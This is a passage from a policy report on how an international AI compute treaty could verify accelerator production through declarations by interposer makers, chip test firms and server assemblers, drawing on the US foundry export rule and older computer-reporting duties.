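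AMD's elevated fan-out bridge (EFB) also uses small pieces of silicon, but holds them in a moulded layer above the substrate. AMD used it in its MI250X accelerator in 2021. *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026) presents it as an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS process. An OSAT can build the moulded layer, but few have a fab to make the bridges, so a foundry usually has to supply them.

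| Design | What carries the dense wiring | Who makes it | Effect on declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | Full silicon interposer | TSMC and outside foundries | Adds each outside foundry |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer and copper layer | TSMC, during packaging | Adds a line to TSMC's declaration |
| CoWoS-L | Polymer and copper layer with silicon bridges | TSMC | Adds a line, unless TSMC buys bridges |
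| EMIB | Silicon bridges in the substrate | Intel | Adds a line to Intel's declaration |
| EFB | Silicon bridges in a moulded layer | An OSAT makes the layer, usually with a foundry's bridges | Adds the foundry |

### Foundries that supply other companies' packages

Some interposers have come from separate makers since at least 2015, when the Taiwanese foundry UMC made the silicon interposer for AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, the first graphics card with HBM. Demand for accelerators is now leading more foundries to make interposers.

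GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that does not make leading-edge logic, agreed in October 2026 to produce silicon interposers for TSMC at Malta, New York. According to Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries reaches agreement to establish U.S.-based supply of silicon interposers*, the deal is worth $2 billion, has an initial term of five years, and should lead to volume production in the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* identifies the parts as CoWoS-S interposers and calls GlobalFoundries a TSMC subcontractor. TSMC would record the wafers it received and GlobalFoundries the wafers it shipped, so there would be a second set of records in a different country.

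Singapore gained another new source of interposers in September 2026, when VSMC, a joint venture between Taiwan's Vanguard International Semiconductor and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, opened a fab there. Ho (2026), in *Inside VSMC's Singapore fab*, describes silicon interposers and power chips as the fab's main contributions to AI. TSMC is a Vanguard shareholder, and has licensed key technology to the company and given it orders, according to a Taiwanese broadcaster's report, 三立新聞網's *世界先進星國12吋廠22個月啟用 台積電DNA助脫胎換骨*. VSMC's records would therefore be a less independent check on TSMC than GlobalFoundries' records.

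UMC is returning to interposers with a different kind of customer, Qualcomm. Its interposer passed Qualcomm's tests and was due to enter mass production in early 2026, according to supply-chain reports in TrendForce's *UMC Reportedly Lands Qualcomm Deal for Advanced Packaging, Mass Production in 1Q26* (2025). A later report, TechNews' *聯電布局先進封裝 DTC 技術展現效益，打入高通供應鏈搭上邊緣 AI 市場* (2026), connects UMC's work for Qualcomm with edge AI, which runs on devices such as phones and PCs. A duty on every interposer maker would therefore cover products not meant for data centres. UMC may still become more relevant, since it plans to expand its advanced packaging with a new fab in Tainan (UMC, 2026).

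The company that sells an interposer may not own a fab. The Taiwanese chip designer AP Memory has interposers with built-in capacitors in volume production, according to *AI晶片掀供電革命！矽電容引爆先進封裝商機 愛普、力積電躍核心* (2026), an article in the investor magazine 理財周刊. AP Memory depends on a foundry to make the wafers, so the foundry should report the production and AP Memory should report only the sale. The magazine also reports that the foundry Powerchip is in Intel's EMIB supply chain, but as a maker of silicon capacitors, which steady the power supply and carry no data between dies.

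OSATs do a growing share of CoWoS work without necessarily making interposers. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, reports that TSMC is passing more wafer probing and on-substrate packaging to Taiwan's ASE. In on-substrate packaging, the interposer arrives with the dies already attached. Zeng expects ASE to take on the full packaging process later. ASE would then need to make or buy interposers, and it should state which in its declaration.

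In mainland China, SJ Semiconductor, which the foundry SMIC and the packaging company JCET founded together, offers packages with silicon interposers. JCET also has its own process based on redistribution layers. Public reporting does not establish which fabs supply the silicon, or how much comes from outside the packaging companies. SMIC and Hua Hong both operate large fabs with suitable older processes. An agreement that included China would have to require each packager to name its interposer and bridge suppliers, because a list based on public sources would probably have gaps.

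### Why older fabs can make them

An ordinary silicon interposer has no transistors, and its copper lines are somewhat less than a micrometre wide, while the features of a modern logic die are tens of nanometres across. Making an interposer therefore doesn't require EUV lithography. VSMC plans processes between 130 and 40 nanometres, which leading fabs introduced in the 2000s. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, describes interposers, vias and embedded capacitors as a fast-growing market for this older production capacity.

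Undeclared interposer makers are much harder to find than undeclared logic fabs, because dozens of fabs that make power chips, display drivers or car components have suitable lithography equipment. Tracking EUV machines or listing leading-edge plants would not reveal them. Satellite images would show nothing unusual either, since these fabs have an ordinary reason to exist.

Silicon interposers need some less common equipment. The fab has to etch deep, narrow holes and fill them with copper. The fab or the packaging plant then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows. Purchases of deep-etching and via-plating machines could give inspectors a lead, but HBM and image-sensor plants use similar machines, so inspectors would need to visit the plant to confirm that it makes interposers.

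The time needed to start production also offers some protection. GlobalFoundries already has a fab and a willing customer but still needs at least 15 months from the agreement to the start of volume production. A state secretly converting a power-chip line would face similar work, although it could accept lower yields than TSMC would.

Interposer declarations are most useful for detecting an undeclared packaging line whose operators already have logic dies and HBM. As with substrates, an order with a declared supplier would show up as an unfamiliar design or customer. If the operators made the interposers in their own old fab, no outside supplier would have a record of them.

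### How many interposers a wafer yields

The B200 shows how to convert a number of wafers into a number of accelerators. TSMC gives an area of 2,700 square millimetres for 3.3 reticle fields, or about 818 per field. Its first CoWoS-L product measured 3.5 fields, or about 2,860 square millimetres. This size fits the B200's two very large logic dies and eight memory stacks, so the calculation assumes a 55 by 52 mm interposer.

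A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimetres. That equals the area of almost 25 interposers of 2,860 square millimetres each, but rectangles leave unusable space around the edge of a circle. The interposers also have to line up in straight rows and columns so that a saw can separate them. The best simple layout has five rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2, or 16 in total. The largest CoWoS-S interposer is slightly smaller, and 16 of those fit as well.

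A wafer count is therefore a coarse measure. Wafers usually travel in carriers of 25, and one carrier holds enough interposers for 400 accelerators of this size. The B200 does about 2.3 times as many calculations per second as the H100, so 400 of them equal roughly 900 H100s. That many chips would reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about two weeks. Zeng puts TSMC's target for CoWoS capacity at 125,000 wafers a month. If all of them carried interposers of this size, a 1 percent undercount would miss enough interposers for 20,000 accelerators a month.

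The conversion rate also changes with each design. TrendForce reported in 2024 that larger interposers were reducing the number of chips per wafer. TSMC was then developing a CoWoS-L interposer of 5.5 reticle fields, about 4,500 square millimetres. If it measured 75 by 60 mm, nine would fit on a wafer. A plant that moved from the smaller design to this one could keep its wafer output constant while its accelerator output fell by 44 percent. A move in the other direction could raise accelerator output with no change in wafer output.

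Interposer makers should therefore report wafers by design, with the number of interposers on each wafer and the number that passed electrical tests. The design fixes the layout, so inspectors could confirm the number per wafer by looking at a single wafer. A plant's total capacity would be much less informative. VSMC's fab should reach 44,000 wafers a month by 2029, according to CNA's *Semiconductor firm VSMC opens first S$8.5 billion plant in Singapore* (2026), but that figure covers all its products. VSMC's chairman has said that demand for interposers influences how the company divides its capacity, according to 三立新聞網's *才開幕就滿單！世界先進：評估在星國蓋第二座12吋晶圓廠*. The share used for interposers could therefore change from one quarter to the next.

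Bridges are harder to use as a check because a few wafers can supply many accelerators. If an accelerator needs ten bridges of 50 square millimetres each, one wafer holds about 1,300 bridges, enough for 130 accelerators, and eight wafers would supply more than 1,000 accelerators. TSMC also says the same bridge can serve several products, so a bridge's design would not always identify the accelerator. For bridge-based packages, the count of finished interposers at the packaging plant is a better figure, but it comes from the plant under inspection.

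### Naming the part or its function

A treaty rule requiring declarations from makers of "silicon interposers" would be clear to factory managers, and inspectors could recognise the product. But it would already miss the silicon bridges EMIB and EFB, and the B200, whose interposer is mostly polymer and copper. It would also miss any glass interposer.

Packaging is also moving from round wafers to rectangular panels. Powertech, a Taiwanese OSAT, plans to begin mass production of panel packages by mid-2027. Demand comes from AMD and Broadcom, and customers have booked most of the planned capacity (Han, 2026, *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp*). Powertech's board has also approved a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, with a planned investment of $400 million (Han, 2026, *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture*).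 A panel half a metre square holds 81 units of 55 by 52 mm, five times as many as a wafer. A declaration form that covers only wafers would therefore record panel production incorrectly or not at all.

Some packages have no separate interposer. SemiWiki describes two versions of TSMC's System-on-Wafer, which joins many chips across an entire wafer. In one, TSMC builds a wafer-sized interposer and then adds the chips. In the other, it places the chips first and builds the wiring directly over them, which produces the same kind of dense connection without a separate interposer.

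A definition based on function would cover all of these designs. It could apply to any layer or piece inside a package, of any material, that carries data between a logic die and HBM. The maker of a silicon interposer can tell whether a design meets this test, because HBM stacks follow an industry standard for the position of their connections. Phone chips without HBM would be exempt, as would separate capacitors. The capacitor exemption matters at GlobalFoundries, whose agreement with TSMC includes capacitor components and interposers.

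The definition would miss accelerators without HBM, such as Groq's chips, which hold their data in memory on the logic die. Many of these need no interposer, so a longer list of interposer makers would not help to count them. Substrate makers' reports would still include their substrates. A state might also develop a different type of stacked memory to avoid the definition. Changing the wording to "HBM or memory with comparable bandwidth" would cover such memory, but would lead to some argument over what counts as comparable.

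The treaty could state the function and list in an annex the parts that currently perform it, with the counting unit for each. The verifying body could then add a glass interposer or a new kind of bridge without renegotiating the treaty. A packaging plant that makes its own dense wiring would report it in its existing declaration, and only an outside supplier would have to file a new one.

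## Final test and the records it produces

Companies that test finished packages have a more direct record of output than substrate or interposer makers do. They connect each package to a test machine and save the result, usually under a unique identifier.

### Four stages of testing

The first test, wafer probing, comes before packaging. A machine presses a card of fine needles onto a die that is still part of the wafer. The needles supply power and test signals, and the tester checks for short circuits, leaking current, broken logic and faulty memory cells. Finding a bad logic die at this stage saves money, because a packager that bonds one to an interposer may also lose the HBM stacks beside it.

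Final test repeats many of these measurements after packaging, since heat and pressure during assembly can crack a die or break a joint. A handling machine places each package in a socket and holds it at a set temperature. The tester can now check the connections that packaging created between the logic die and the HBM, and measure how fast the package runs and how much power it draws.

Some packages have weak spots that would fail within weeks. Burn-in runs packages hot and at raised voltage for hours, so that the weak ones fail at the test firm instead of in a data centre. Nvidia's B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, so running a hundred of them at full power would take around 100 kilowatts and enough cooling to remove that heat.

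In system-level test, a machine puts the package on a board similar to the one in a server and runs real software on it. This catches faults that short test signals miss, such as errors that appear only when the whole chip is busy.

| Stage | What goes into the machine | What it measures | Typical time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer probing | Die on an uncut wafer | Short circuits, leakage, logic and memory faults | Tens of seconds to several minutes |
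| Final test | Finished package | The same, plus HBM connections, speed and power | Several minutes or more |
| Burn-in | Finished package | Survival under heat and high voltage | Hours |
| System-level test | Finished package on a board | Behaviour with real software | Minutes to more than an hour |

The times are approximate and tend to be longer for packages with more dies. Companies don't always use all four stages, and some run final test twice, before and after burn-in.

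### What the tester saves for each unit

Most testers can save results in the Standard Test Data Format, which the equipment maker Teradyne introduced in the 1980s. A file starts with the lot number, part type, tester and test program. Each unit then has its own entry, with an identifier, a pass or fail result, a category number called a bin, and the test time. For a die on a wafer, the entry also gives its row and column. The format also has fields for the total number of units tested, retested and passed. A test firm could therefore prepare a declaration from files it already keeps.

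The identifier often comes from the chip itself. Many large dies have fuses that permanently store a number, which usually encodes the wafer and the die's position on it. A tester can read this number electronically, even if someone has ground the printed code off the package. HBM stacks also store serial numbers, which a tester can read through a standard test port. If the test program saves all these numbers, a single entry links an accelerator to its logic wafer and each of its memory stacks.

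Bins record the speed grade or product version. The H100's die has 144 blocks of processing cores, but Nvidia's server module uses only 132 of them and its original plug-in card uses 114. A die with too many faulty blocks for the module can still pass as a card, which has 14 percent fewer working blocks. A verifying body that counts in H100-equivalents would therefore need the number of passes in each bin.

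It would also need to know what happened to the packages that failed. A package that fails because it draws too much power or has one bad memory stack may still be able to train a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts broken chips as working until their destruction is certified, and this rule should therefore cover test rejects too.

### The companies that test accelerators

Nvidia relies heavily on King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing specialist, to test its data-centre GPUs. KYEC does wafer probing, final test and burn-in at several plants in northern Taiwan. It is the clearest case of a test firm whose records would be independent of the packager's, since TSMC packages the GPUs.

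ASE, the world's largest OSAT, packages and tests chips, as does its subsidiary SPIL. Amkor, an American company with most of its plants in Asia, does the same. Foundries also do some of this work. TSMC, for example, probes wafers in its own plants.

Tongfu Microelectronics, based in Nantong, is probably the most important company in mainland China for an agreement. In 2016 it bought 85 percent stakes in AMD's packaging and test plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, and it still packages and tests AMD processors. If the duty to declare applied site by site, Malaysia would be responsible for the Penang plant's declaration, even though the plant's majority owner is Chinese.

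Tongfu has also acquired 26 percent of King Long Technology, KYEC's former subsidiary in Suzhou. KYEC decided in 2024 to sell its stake and leave the mainland, so inspectors can no longer compare the plant's sales with a Taiwanese parent's accounts.

Other Chinese test providers include JCET, which also packages chips, and V-Test, an independent test company in Shanghai. Chinese accelerator designers such as Huawei and Cambricon disclose little about which companies test their products. As with interposers, an agreement would have to require each packager to name the companies that receive its output.

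### Counting packages instead of tests

A test log can greatly overstate output because the same package may go through several machines. Suppose a plant sends 1,000 packages to final test and 900 pass on the first attempt. The test firm cleans the sockets and retests the other 100, and 40 of them pass. The 940 good packages then go to system-level test, where 920 pass.

The logs now contain 2,040 tests and 1,860 passes, but only 920 working accelerators have completed both stages. The correct method is to count distinct identifiers whose last required test was a pass. This method would also work for packages that customers return for checking, because their identifiers would match earlier entries.

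When several sites test the same package, only the site that does the last test should report it as finished. Earlier sites could report it as a transfer. If KYEC did the final test and another company then did the system-level test, KYEC would report 940 packages sent on, and the other company would report 920 finished accelerators and 20 failures.

A useful declaration would give, for each part number, the packages received, the distinct units that passed in each bin, the failures, the closing stock and the recipients of each shipment. These figures could go directly into a material balance. Engineering samples would need their own line, because companies test them many times and some never become products.

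Test firms would probably object most to reporting failures. Passes divided by packages received gives the yield, which shows how well a company's manufacturing works, and chip designers guard it closely. The verifying body needs the number of failures to account for every package, but not which tests each failed package did not pass.

The chip designer often has a second copy of the results, because it usually writes or approves the test program and needs the data to find manufacturing problems. A test firm that deleted 1,000 passing results would then also have to change the designer's copy, or persuade the designer to do so. As with substrate records, this would be much easier if one government could give orders to both companies.

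### Packages that avoid the test firm

Test records are the most direct count of working accelerators before they go into servers, but they cover only packages that reach the tester. A packaging plant that wanted to hide 10,000 units would test them itself, use another company or skip the test rather than send them to KYEC under their real part number.

Many packagers do their own testing. When ASE packages and tests the same accelerator, it controls both the packaging count and the test count, so a manager who hides output from one can hide it from the other. The test files would therefore not be an outside check, even if the test floor were listed as a separate declarant. They would still help inspectors at the plant, because a false file would have to match the machine logs, fuse numbers and the designer's copy to go unnoticed.

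A hidden packaging line would need very little test equipment. Suppose final test takes ten minutes and system-level test takes an hour, and each machine handles one package at a time and runs for 85 percent of the day. A line making 100,000 accelerators a year would produce about 274 a day, which three testers and 14 system-level test positions could handle. Ordinary chip companies buy far more than that, so records of tester sales are unlikely to expose such a line.

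The operators might not need those machines. If 95 percent of their packages work, about a third of eight-accelerator baseboards would have at least one bad unit (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 percent). Technicians could start the server, find the faulty accelerator modules and replace them. This would be too wasteful for a company that sells millions of accelerators, but a government that wants a few thousand in secret might accept the waste.

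An honest test firm could still expose some kinds of cheating. It would notice packages with an unfamiliar part number, and its shipment records would show where accelerators went after testing. It could reveal packages removed before they arrived only by comparison with the packager's figures.

### The US rule of January 2025

The closest precedent for a duty on packaging and test firms is a US export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 16 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment (BIS 2025). Companies had to comply from 31 January.

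The rule deals with customers who lie to foundries about what a chip can do. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit in US controls. A customer could order a die with just below 50 billion transistors and have an OSAT put it into a more powerful package. The foundry might not know, because its contract could forbid it from analysing the design file.

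In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after finding that a die it had made for Sophgo matched one in a Huawei accelerator.

The rule reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or OSAT exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. If it can't rebut the presumption, it must follow all the licence requirements for controlled chips. BIS provided three ways to rebut it, and narrowed two of them in November 2026.

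| Who makes the statement | What the statement says | Position since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised chip designer | The chip's performance is below the control limit | Still available |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | The package has fewer transistors than the limit | Unavailable for designers from certain countries |
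| An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The package has fewer transistors than the limit | Unavailable for designers from certain countries |

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text gives no separate figure for 2028.

#### How an OSAT arrives at a transistor count

The transistor count is an estimate that needs no electrical test. The OSAT multiplies the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the die's manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds the results for all such dies in the package.

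If a process fits 140 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 150 square millimetres counts as 21 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 42 billion, which is above it. The reason for asking the packager is that it can see both dies, while the foundry may know only about the single die.

The estimate tends to be high because few designs use the full density of the process. At the same density, the H100's 814-square-millimetre die would count as 114 billion transistors, but Nvidia gives the number as 80 billion. This error is acceptable in an export control because it makes the rule stricter. It would matter more in a declaration that used transistor counts to estimate computing power.

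The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) pointed out that the foundry needed the OSAT's statement before it could ship the wafer. The final package did not exist at that point, so the OSAT could only describe the planned design. A production declaration avoids this problem because companies file it after the work is done.

The other problem is who can make the statement. The rule let companies that only test chips apply for approval, but SIA argued that they cannot confirm the transistor count and that only the packager can. It asked BIS to limit the list to designers and packagers. The packager is a better source than the test firm on which dies an accelerator contains, though the test firm can prove that the accelerator works.

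#### The lists, and KYEC's absence

The first list of approved OSATs had 24 companies. BIS looked for companies that already worked on advanced logic chips and had their headquarters outside Macau and the embargoed countries, which include China. US agencies then vetted each one. The list includes ASE, Amkor and Powertech, and companies better known as foundries or chipmakers, such as TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries, Intel and Samsung.

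KYEC is not on the list, and BIS did not explain why. A preference for packagers can't be the whole reason, because the list includes Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, which mainly do testing. The omission has little effect on Nvidia's accelerators. They are above the control limit, so nobody could truthfully rebut the presumption for them, and KYEC could test them all without making a statement under the rule.

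Shinko Electric, the Japanese substrate maker, is on the list. It also assembles chip packages, and the rule treats it as an OSAT. It may state a package's transistor count but has no duty to report the substrates it sells. Its listing therefore sets no precedent for declarations from Ibiden or Unimicron.

The separate list of approved chip designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, but also Boeing and the payments company Block. Other designers could count as "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, had no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agreed to supply information. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that no list of authorised designers exists, so a company has to check the criteria itself.

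New applicants for either list must describe their ownership, the advanced chips they expect to handle and the chips' known uses. They must also keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. These requirements are fairly close to what a verifying body would want from a test firm. But BIS itself put the first 24 OSATs on the list, and nothing in the rule shows that they had accepted the same terms.

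#### Quarterly reports from the foundries

The rule's only regular reports come from foundries. Every quarter, a foundry must list the controlled chips it sold to each authorised designer, with product names and quantities. It must also submit a questionnaire about the designer. The questions include whether the company lacks a website, is paying too much, or has given a freight forwarder as the final destination.

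BIS says this arrangement imposes the least burden because few foundries can make such chips, and those foundries deal with many designers and OSATs, so they can collect the information and help verify it. BIS estimated that the new reports and list applications would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That averages less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems optimistic for a company that has to investigate a new customer.

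The reports leave out most accelerators because foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Broadcom. The reports are meant to monitor newer and less familiar customers. A verifying body that received them would learn about a start-up's first few thousand chips but not about the millions that Nvidia buys.

OSATs file no quarterly counts. Their statements cover the type of package, but not how many packages they made, how many passed final test or who received them. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so the rule also requires nothing of a server assembler that later mounts the package on a board.

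#### Changes up to December 2026

The list of OSATs appears to have changed little, if at all. The official list, BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025), had the same 24 names in June 2025. In November 2026 the South Korean trade paper ETNews (2026) still counted 24, six of them South Korean. Because the total is unchanged, BIS has probably not added KYEC.

Authorised designers were originally due to lose their automatic status on 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, and BIS predicted that 20 more designers would gain approval as a result. After that date, a designer keeps authorised status for only 180 days after applying.

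A much larger change came on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It mainly concerns Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, but it also limits the statements that foundries and OSATs can make. For some designers, a transistor count from a trusted company is no longer enough. According to ETNews, these are designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Unless they qualify as approved or authorised designers, their foundry must treat the chip as controlled.

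The paper describes the practice BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors could set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and order them from a South Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Each OSAT's statement could be true even though the buyer was evading the control. BIS had to look at who owned the designer because die area and test results don't show ownership.

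The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule one day before the foundry rule, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), licence requirements based on destination now cover three groups of countries and the five that BIS added. The foundry rule's presumption remains, but there are fewer ways to rebut it. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could change again.

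### What the US rule can teach a treaty

The rule is good evidence that a government can put packaging and test firms into a legal category, list them by name and ask them for formal statements about chips. The listed companies come from several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Malaysia and Brazil. The rule also shows the advantage of measurable terms, because an inspector can measure a die and see whether HBM is beside it, but would struggle to prove what a designer intended the chip for.

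The BIS scheme for approved OSATs offers little support for using test firms to count accelerators, because BIS never asked them to. An approved OSAT helps its customer by stating that a package is below a limit, whereas a treaty would need a complete count of the packages above it.

A greater difficulty is that the rule depends on trust. BIS refuses to list any OSAT whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, on the grounds that such a company could face pressure to give foundries false information. That reasoning makes sense for an export control aimed largely at China. But an agreement that included China would have to accept declarations from Tongfu and JCET, and Chinese officials could raise the same objection to Amkor. The verifying body would therefore have to assume that any test firm could be under pressure from its government, and check a sample of packages against the fuse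 numbers in its files.

The United States also has leverage that an international organisation would lack. Advanced chip production depends on American technology, which gives BIS legal reach over foreign foundries and OSATs. If no acceptable company vouches for a chip, BIS can require a licence and refuse to grant one. A verifying body would have similar leverage only if the agreement let it stop shipments or production, as Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues does for unmonitored plants.

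The rule lists companies instead of sites. SIA complained that the rule left unclear whether approval of a parent extended to its subsidiaries, and asked BIS to include them all. That solution would not work for a treaty, because one company may test accelerators in one building and phone chips in another, and inspectors need the address where the packages are. So each test site that handles accelerators should file its own figures, even if its parent company submits the form.

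## Board and server assembly

An accelerator that has passed its last test still needs a circuit board, power, cooling and network connections before it can work. Server assemblers provide these. Their factory records show which accelerators went into each machine and where the assembler sent it.

### From package to tested rack

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that reached customers in 2025, is a good example of current practice. The 72 in its name is the number of GPU packages that work together inside it.

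| Part | Number in one rack |
|---|---|
| GPU packages | 72 |
| Logic dies in those packages | 144 |
| HBM stacks in those packages | 576 |
| Grace processors (Nvidia's general-purpose CPU) | 36 |
| Boards with two GPUs and one CPU | 36 |
| Compute trays | 18 |
| Switch chips | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 |

Assembly starts with the board. A machine prints solder paste on it and places two GPU packages, a Grace processor and many smaller parts. An oven then melts the solder. The joints under each package are hidden, so the factory X-rays them to check them.

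Workers fit two boards into a compute tray, along with network cards, storage drives and cold plates that carry liquid over the chips. They start the tray and run diagnostic software. They then install the trays in a cabinet with power supplies, coolant pipes and switch trays, which pass data between GPUs. More than 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs to the switches. The full rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes.

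Before shipping the rack, the assembler connects it to power and coolant and runs all 72 GPUs together, often for a day or more. The rack draws well over 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary electronics factory can't supply without new equipment. Technicians replace any tray that leaks or fails, and a replaced tray may end up in a different rack, so a declaration should describe the rack as shipped. After the test, workers drain the coolant and crate the rack, and technicians at the data centre connect it and test it again.

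One missing rack could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about ten weeks. They compare chips by their speed at 16-bit arithmetic. Each GPU in the rack is about as fast as a B200 by that measure, so the rack is equivalent to roughly 165 H100s.

### Who builds the servers, and where

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) distinguishes original equipment manufacturers, which sell servers under their own brand, from original design manufacturers, which build them for other companies. Dell, HPE and Lenovo are in the first group, and Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec and Foxconn are in the second. In practice the groups overlap. Dell designs its servers but pays contract manufacturers, including Wistron, to build many of them.

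| Company | Main work on AI servers | Where it assembles |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | GPU modules, boards, servers and racks | Taiwan, mainland China, Mexico, United States |
| Quanta | Servers and racks for cloud companies | Taiwan, United States, Thailand |
| Wistron | Boards for Nvidia, servers for brands such as Dell | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary | Servers and racks for cloud companies | Taiwan, Mexico, Malaysia |
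| Inventec | Server boards and complete servers | Taiwan, mainland China, Mexico |
| Supermicro | Servers and racks under its own brand | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Malaysia |
| Inspur, xFusion and H3C | Servers, mostly for Chinese customers | Mainland China |

The locations are examples and change quickly. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build racks for it in Houston and Wistron would do so near Dallas. An assembler's nationality is also a poor guide to where its factories are. Foxconn does much of its server business through Foxconn Industrial Internet, which is listed in Shanghai but also has factories outside China.

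Huawei designs its own accelerators and server systems and has Chinese partners build many of the servers. If those partners became declarants, their returns would add a record from another company but not from another country. Returns from Chinese substrate makers would have the same weakness.

Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that server assembly is "much more difficult to trace" than chipmaking because a rack contains thousands of cheaper parts besides its accelerators. They add that assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to data centres, such as Mexico.

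This is a serious warning about the tier, but it comes from a study of national accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues wanted to know how much American spending on AI goes to imports, and they describe the difficulty without measuring it. A verifying body can follow 72 numbered GPUs and ignore the fans, cables and pipes that an economist has to trace to find where a server's value was added.

The spread of locations is a problem for both board and server assembly. An assembler can open a line in any ordinary industrial building with enough power, so a list of sites would soon be out of date. The agreement could require each site to register before it receives any accelerators. The company that ships boards to the site would give the address in its own return, which would reveal any unregistered site.

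### Who owns the chips during assembly

An accelerator can change owners several times on its way to a data centre. Nvidia typically pays for the packaged and tested GPU, has a contractor mount it on a board, and sells the board. A server assembler may buy the board and charge its own customer for the complete server. Under the other common arrangement, consignment, a cloud company buys the boards and sends them to an assembler, which charges only for its work.

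Company accounts are a poor basis for counting accelerators. A $3 million rack with 72 GPUs might add its full value to an assembler's revenue under one contract and a small fraction of it under another. The same factory may also handle a GPU twice, once when it makes the board for Nvidia and again when it builds the server for another customer.

The company with physical custody of the accelerators should declare them and name their owner in a separate field. This would settle whether a contract manufacturer that never owns the chips has to report them, which the Secure Chips Agreement leaves open.

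### Which chip is in which server

Assemblers give every rack, tray and board a serial number, and their factory software records which part went into which. These records link a rack's serial number to 18 compute trays, each tray to two boards, and each board to two GPUs. Workers scan printed codes as they install parts, and test software later reads the identifiers stored in the chips.

No company earlier in the supply chain has this information. A substrate maker can't know which server its product ended up in, and a test firm's shipping records stop at the next factory. Nvidia knows which boards it sold to each server maker, but usually not which customer received each board.

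The assembler has commercial reasons to keep these records. If a batch of memory turns out to be faulty, the assembler needs to know which racks contain it. Its customers also want a list of parts for their own inventories and warranty claims.

A test firm identifies a GPU package by the number in its fuses, while a server factory may work mainly from the serial number printed on the board. The board maker handles both the bare package and the finished board, so it is well placed to record the two numbers together. If it didn't report both, inspectors could struggle to match a test firm's file to a server.

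A useful declaration would list each server or rack that left the site, with the identifiers of its accelerators, the shipping date, the carrier, the delivery address, the buyer and the stated end user. To account for accelerators still in the building, it would also give the numbers received, installed, returned and held in stock.

### An older duty to report computers by serial number

US exporters already have to report much of this for one class of powerful computer. In 1997 Congress ordered the government to check on such computers after their export to certain countries, because it feared that buyers might use them to design weapons. The export regulations still include a reporting requirement, in BIS's *Part 743*.

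Exporters must file a report with BIS when they ship high-performance computers above a set speed to Computer Tier 3, a group of countries that includes China. The report is due by the last day of the month after the export. It must give the end user's name, address and telephone number, the carrier, the waybill number, and the quantities by model and serial number. The exporter also certifies that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

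The duty covers parts that upgrade a computer already exported. A similar clause would be useful in an AI agreement, because without one a customer could buy a small server and add boards later.

These reports are closer to what a verifying body needs than foundries' quarterly reports to BIS, which give product names and quantities but no serial numbers. They show that exporters can send serial numbers and a delivery address to a government within two months, though not that the method would work for millions of accelerators, since exporters sold far fewer of these computers.

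The rule would have to change because it measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulations, whereas AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B300 has only a small fraction of the H100's 64-bit speed, so the current measure would rank a B300 server far below an older H100 server.

The duty to file also depends on the destination listed in the paperwork. Someone who intends to divert a server can name a buyer in a country outside Tier 3, and the exporter then has nothing to file. An agreement would have to cover every shipment, including domestic ones.

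### Servers that did not stay with their declared buyers

Recent prosecutions give some idea of how well such returns would have worked if every assembler had filed them on the old US timetable, with accelerator identifiers and for all destinations.

#### The Supermicro case

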